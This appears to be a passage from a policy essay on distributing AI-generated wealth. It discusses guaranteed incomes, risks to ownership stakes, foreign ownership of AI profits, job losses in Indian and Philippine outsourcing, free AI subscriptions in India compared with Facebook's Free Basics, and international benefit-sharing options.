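The Brazilian results are a reason to avoid support that an official can grant or refuse. If a mayor decides who gets $10,000 a year, each recipient has a reason to stay on good terms with him. If the law gives the money to everyone who meets a simple test, recipients can criticise the mayor and still get paid, provided that the payment arrives automatically and a court will hear their case if it stops. A company that can close a free AI account has much the same power over its users as the mayor has over recipients, except that users may be able to find another company.

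It also matters what happens if legislators do nothing. Alaskans get no dividend unless legislators approve it each year, whereas a personal stake stays with its owner unless someone passes a law to take it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the yearly chance of a serious cut is 5% for a payment that needs annual approval and 1% for a personal stake. The chance of avoiding a cut for 20 years is then about 36% for the payment and 82% for the stake. A law that makes a basic income permanent and indexes it could provide some of the same protection, because legislators would have to act to cut it.

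Universal support is harder to remove than support for a small group. Suppose 5% of adults receive $10,000 a year each. A government that cancelled their payments could give every other adult about $526 a year, so 95% of voters would gain. If everyone receives the same payment, no such majority exists. In Iran, for example, public pressure stopped the government from removing most of the richest fifth from its cash scheme.

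A majority can change who qualifies for universal payments. It could exclude recent immigrants, prisoners or people who live abroad, and share the savings. Universal payments also spread the money thinly. A possible compromise is to give everyone a legal right to help if they lose their income. Only some people would receive money at any one time, but most would know that they might need it, as they do with pensions and disability benefits.

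### What protects ownership

Shares are only as safe as the law that protects them. Kulveit and colleagues note that states have often seized property and revoked rights. Even rich companies with good lawyers have lost assets this way. According to Andersen and Ross, nearly all oil exporters in the developing world seized the assets of foreign oil companies, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s.

Governments have also taken savings from their own citizens. In 2008 Argentina moved millions of people's private pension accounts, worth more than $20 billion, into the state system and promised the holders public pensions in return. In 2010 Hungary's government said that anyone who kept a private pension account would stop earning a state pension, and nearly all account holders gave theirs up. Both governments were elected, and the savings had been in people's own names. A government could likewise take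 personal stakes in AI companies during a budget crisis, when people might need them most.

A government could take most of the income from shares without taking the shares themselves. Someone with a $300,000 stake that yields 4% receives $12,000 a year, and a yearly tax of 3% on the value of the stake would take $9,000 of that. Large owners would pay much more and would lobby against the tax. Their lobbying would also help small owners, unless the large owners won an exemption only for themselves. An exemption for the first $300,000 would protect small stakes, but a later government could remove it.

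Other owners can reduce the income too. A founder with most of the votes could have the company spend its profits on new data centres instead of dividends. The small owners' shares might become more valuable, but people who relied on the dividends would have to sell some shares, if the rules allowed it. The founder could also have the company overpay another firm he owns for services, which would move money from the small owners to him. Company law in many countries limits such deals, but a shareholder who loses $50 a year won't hire a lawyer over it. Small owners need a class action, or a regulator or public fund that will bring the case for them.

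These protections are easier to win while governments and companies still need people's work. *A small sketch of a vital problem*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises people to "get your guarantees upfront" and not wait until their labour has lost its bargaining power. A constitutional guarantee is harder to repeal than an ordinary law, but it protects only what its wording covers. Alaska's constitution, for example, protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund but not the dividend paid to residents.

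## Households in countries without leading AI companies

The owners, offices and profits of the leading AI companies are mostly in the United States and China. Most other governments therefore have little AI profit to tax and no AI shares to hand out, so voters in Kenya or Peru have less to gain than American voters from pressing their government for a share. Cheap and free services may be the main gain that reaches families in these countries, while some of them lose jobs to the same technology.

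### Profits that leave the country

Growiec and colleagues include foreign ownership in their model. Leaving out taxes and transfers, it gives

**residents' income = wages + (1 − f) × capital income + (1 − g) × AI income**

where f is the share of the country's physical capital that foreigners own and g is the share of its AI that they own.

Suppose a country's output doubles from 100 to 200. Wages fall from 60 to 20, capital income rises from 35 to 160, and AI income rises from 5 to 20. If foreigners own all of the AI, residents receive:

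| Capital that foreigners own | Residents' income before | Residents' income after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 180 |
| Half | 77.5 | 100 |
| 90% | 63.5 | 36 |

In the last row, the country produces twice as much but its people are much poorer. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality among residents is the same whether the income they don't receive goes to foreigners or to an AI system that controls its own wealth.

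A government can still tax factories and robots inside its borders, whoever owns them. In the last row, a 20% tax on foreigners' capital income would raise 28.8. If the government gave that to residents, they would have 64.8, slightly more than they started with. But a company that serves customers from a data centre in Virginia has no machines in the country to tax.

The model also leaves out income from assets that residents own abroad. That matters for Norway, which has no leading AI company but owns shares in many through its oil fund. Most countries have no comparable fund.

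### Export jobs

Suppose an American bank pays a call centre in Manila $20 million a year and then replaces it with AI that costs $2 million. The bank's owners and customers gain $18 million. The call centre's staff lose their wages, nearby shops lose customers and the Philippine government loses tax revenue. The Philippine government can't tax the bank's extra profit to help the staff, as the American government could if the call centre were in Ohio.

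Many jobs are at stake. Call centres and other office services employed about 1.8 million people in the Philippines in 2024 and earned about $38 billion. India's technology and business services industry employed about 5.8 million people in early 2025.

Losing exports can also weaken the currency, because foreigners need fewer pesos. If the peso loses 20% of its value against the dollar, imported medicine that cost 100 pesos costs 125. A family could face higher prices even if nobody in it worked in a call centre.

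It is hard to tell how far AI has already replaced workers in these countries. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software exporter, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive blamed mismatched skills rather than AI. The company is also moving into data centres, which need far fewer workers than software projects. OpenAI will be its first data-centre customer, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026).

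Countries that export few computer-based services have less to lose from AI. Most people in Malawi farm, so AI that can only do computer work threatens few of their jobs, and a free AI medical adviser could greatly help a village without a doctor.

### Access, resources or money

Foreign companies and governments could offer more than free accounts. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three things they could share: access to AI systems, resources for developing AI, and money. Some supporters of sharing want to reduce poverty, while others want poorer countries to be able to develop and regulate AI themselves. Leading countries may also have their own reasons to share, such as winning customers and allies.

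Giving other countries access to AI serves the interests of the countries that sell it well. America's Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign buyers pay for American goods, approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help countries buy American AI. Rich countries could go much further and subsidise AI for poor countries, as they do vaccines. But about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet. In sub-Saharan Africa, one survey found that 47% of people in towns had internet access, compared with 12% in the countryside.

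Price is another obstacle. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues doubted that companies would charge much less in poor countries, since some were already losing money and users elsewhere could pretend to live there. But later that year OpenAI launched a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, in India for ₹399 (less than $5) a month. The same plan costs $8 in the United States.

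Sharing computing power, data and training suits countries that want to build their own AI, perhaps in languages that the big models handle badly. Several governments could share a pool of chips, much as European countries share the particle accelerators at CERN. India's government rents chips to local developers at a subsidised price, about ₹65 an hour in late 2025. But chips are of little use without engineers, and only about a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. Leading countries may also refuse to share chips for fear of helping a rival or a terrorist group.

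Money is more flexible than free AI services or ownership, and it can go directly to the poorest people. It also costs the donor country the most and does the least to support that country's exports.

A leading country could ask for something in return. Dennis and colleagues mention Atoms for Peace, an American programme from the 1950s that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit the danger from weapons. In a similar bargain, a leading country could share AI with countries that followed safety rules. But a powerful country could also abuse such bargains by restricting exports that would otherwise reach poorer countries through ordinary trade, then offering to relax the restrictions in exchange for concessions.

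Dennis and colleagues also consider whether sharing is needed at all, since markets may spread AI quickly without it. This is a good objection to subsidising access. In January 2025, sending a leading model a million tokens and receiving a million back cost about $18, or 9% of India's monthly GDP per person. If the price of an equally capable model has since fallen even 5-fold a year, the same number of tokens now costs less than a dollar. It is a much weaker objection to sharing money, because cheaper AI doesn't give a dismissed call-centre worker an income.

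### Free subscriptions in India

In 2025 three AI companies gave Indians free access to products that normally require a subscription, two of them through telephone companies:

| Offer | Free period | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro, through Airtel | 1 year, from July 2025 | For Airtel's roughly 360 million customers; normally about ₹17,000 a year |
| Google AI Pro, through Jio | 18 months, from October 2025 | Customers must stay on a 5G plan of ₹349 or more; worth ₹35,100 |
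| ChatGPT Go, directly from OpenAI | 1 year, from 4 November 2025 | Renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels |

The companies had commercial reasons to be generous. In *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*, Bordoloi (2025) calls India a key market in the "gold rush" for the next billion AI users.

The Jio offer isn't free for everyone. A student who would otherwise choose a plan that costs ₹100 a month less pays an extra ₹1,800 over the 18 months. That is still a bargain if she values Google AI Pro at close to its usual price, but not if she rarely uses it.

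OpenAI said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in India. According to EconoTimes, the company's managing director for India, Prabhjeet Singh, said in November that the number had doubled since January and was the highest of any country. These figures include people on the ordinary free version, so they don't measure how many took up the free year of ChatGPT Go.

The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended in early November 2026. From then on, users had to cancel or pay ₹399 a month, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). The subscription costs roughly 10% of average monthly spending per person in Indian villages (about ₹4,100) and 6% in towns (about ₹7,000), based on an official survey for 2023–24. Singh said that turning users into paying subscribers was a challenge but gave no figure for how many pay, so it isn't clear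 how many people stayed after their free year.

Threatening to leave seems to have helped some users. Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, reports that some subscribers who tried to cancel were offered three months at ₹99 a month, a quarter of the normal price. The offer could appear after they said that the price was the problem and that they would use Google's Gemini instead. OpenAI had a reason to offer the discount because Jio was giving away Gemini.

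That competition is already weakening. By mid-November Jio had stopped offering free Google AI Pro to new customers and was promoting the design software Canva instead, according to Chouhan's *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users* (2026). People who had already claimed the offer keep it for the full 18 months, so the first will lose it in spring 2027. IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026) reports that in August, ahead of a planned stock market listing, OpenAI announced adverts for Indian users of the free and Go versions of ChatGPT.

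Indian users have done fairly well so far. They got a year or more of good AI for little or nothing, and anyone who cancels ChatGPT Go can still use the free version. But none of the offers gave them a right to the service or a share of the companies' later profits.

### Facebook's Free Basics

People in India had argued about free digital services before. In February 2015 Facebook and the telephone company Reliance Communications launched an app, later renamed Free Basics, that let people use certain websites without paying for data. It offered simple versions of Facebook, Wikipedia and sites with news, weather, job adverts and health advice. It left out most of the web, and Facebook set the technical rules a site had to meet to join.

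Facebook argued that some internet access was better than none, and that people who tried it would soon pay for more. Critics objected that a family that could reach only the services Facebook selected would use Facebook even if something better existed. A new Indian company would find it hard to compete with a rival that cost nothing to visit.

On 8 February 2016 India's telecoms regulator banned operators from charging different prices for data depending on the content. It worried that operators would gain the power to steer what people saw online, and that newcomers to the internet wouldn't know what they were missing. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days.

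Studies elsewhere suggest that Facebook overestimated how many people such services would bring online. In 2016 the Alliance for Affordable Internet published a survey of 8,000 mobile phone users in eight countries, including India. Only about 12% of those who had used free access to selected sites said they first got online that way. If their access had to be limited, 82% of users preferred the whole internet with a cap on time or data to unlimited use of a few sites. Global Voices, a network of writers and activists, tested Free Basics in six countries in 2017 and found few local services and poor coverage of local languages.

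Romanosky and Chetty interviewed 35 users of Facebook's Free Basics in South Africa for a 2018 study and found that the service lowered their data costs. But The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022, based on internal Facebook documents, that software faults had led mobile operators to charge people for data that Facebook had told them was free. The charges reached an estimated $7.8 million a month across several countries in 2021.

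Despite the ban, Indians were soon able to get online cheaply. In September 2016 Jio launched a new mobile network with several months of free data for the whole internet, and its rivals cut their prices. According to the regulator, the average price of a gigabyte fell from ₹269 in 2014 to about ₹12 in 2018. The ban didn't cause that fall, but it meant that people got cheap access to the whole internet through competition, rather than free access to a few sites.

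The AI offers seem to fall outside the 2016 rule, because they discount a subscription rather than the data people use. They also restrict users less than Free Basics did, since someone with a free year of ChatGPT can still open Gemini. Free AI could still have a similar effect to Free Basics if people increasingly got news, shopping advice and job adverts from one assistant instead of visiting websites.

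### Restrictions from abroad

A family that relies on foreign AI can lose access to it because of a dispute it has nothing to do with. Dennis and colleagues list seven countries, including Iran, Venezuela and China, where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in January 2025. They warn that a country that has built AI into its economy and public services could be worse off after losing it than if it had never had it.

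In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union put sanctions on the refiner. India hadn't agreed to those sanctions. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A large company could afford a lawsuit, but a family that lost its AI tutor probably couldn't.

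Governments can also restrict the chips that AI runs on. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Those companies had been using American-designed chips in other countries without importing them.

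The rule targets Chinese companies' use of chips, so it doesn't stop an Indian student from using ChatGPT or a Kenyan company from renting a server for its own work. It could still affect them indirectly, because many of the best downloadable models are Chinese. The Business Times (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. People who depend on its free models would then use old ones for longer. But data centres in Asia that lose Chinese customers may offer cheaper computing power to local companies.

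### Running models locally

A country can protect itself against such restrictions by running downloadable models on its own computers. Suppose a group of schools spends $150,000 on a machine that can run a very good model, including four years of electricity and repairs. If 5,000 pupils share the machine, it costs $7.50 per pupil a year, compared with ₹4,788 (over $50) for ChatGPT Go.

The main difficulty is keeping a local AI system running. Someone has to repair the machine, adapt the model to local languages and replace it when a better one appears, and people with those skills can often earn more abroad. Schools without steady electricity or a good internet connection would need those first. Dennis and colleagues recommend paying for such infrastructure immediately, because it is useful even without AI and carries few risks, but it won't replace lost wages.

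### Taxing foreign AI services

A tax on what foreign companies earn from local customers needs no savings and could start within a year or two. But it would raise little while most people use free versions. If 100 million Indians paid ₹399 a month, OpenAI would collect about ₹480 billion a year. A 5% tax would raise ₹24 billion of that, or ₹17 (about 20 US cents) for each person in India. Customers might also pay part of the tax through higher prices.

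The revenue would grow if companies and families spent far more on AI, but a foreign government might then object more strongly. In June 2025 Canada dropped its 3% tax on digital services a day before large American companies were due to start paying, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. India introduced taxes on foreign online companies in 2016 and 2020 but abolished the last of them in April 2025, during negotiations over American tariffs. A small country that sells most of its exports to the United States would find it even harder to keep such a tax.

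### Buying shares abroad

A national fund can already buy shares in foreign AI companies, without anyone having to agree to share the gains. For a country such as the Philippines, these shares would hedge against losing call-centre exports to AI.

But to replace $38 billion a year at a 4% return, the fund would need $950 billion of shares, about twice the Philippines' yearly output. The country's existing sovereign wealth fund, created in 2023, has authorised capital of roughly $9 billion. If AI shares rose tenfold before the jobs disappeared, $95 billion invested now would be enough, but even that is most of the country's foreign currency reserves. Using them would leave it unable to defend its currency in a crisis. If AI shares fell instead, a poor country would lose money it could have spent on schools or clinics.

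Dennis and colleagues discuss a version in which several governments buy AI shares together and distribute the dividends internationally. Rich members could pay for most of the shares. Either kind of fund would depend on the companies' home country to respect its ownership. In 2022, Western governments froze around $300 billion of Russia's reserves. Few countries need to fear anything that drastic, but a dispute could delay payments when people needed them.

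### Cash from abroad

Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. Giving each of them $22.50 a month, the amount adults received in the long Kenyan trial, would cost about $189 billion a year. That is almost as much as the roughly $212 billion rich countries gave in official aid in 2024, but only 1.4% of the $14 trillion at which American politicians valued the leading AI companies in 2026. The payments could go straight to people's phones where mobile money is common.

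The main difficulty is finding someone who will keep paying. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries gave more than the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income in aid. In 2025 the Trump administration closed America's main aid agency and cancelled most of its programmes, and the families who lost support had no vote in American elections.

Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to share their profits before they know how much they will earn. Each company would commit to giving away part of any profits above a very high level, such as a noticeable share of the world's output. The promise costs little when a company makes it, but the company has a strong reason to escape it if the profits arrive. OpenAI once capped what its investors could earn and promised the rest to its non-profit parent, but it removed the cap in 2025 when it restructured to attract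 investment.

A one-off gift of shares would be harder to withdraw than a yearly payment. A global fund earning a 4% return would need about $4.7 trillion of shares, or a third of those AI companies, to pay $189 billion a year. The Sanders bill would take a half stake in them for Americans alone.
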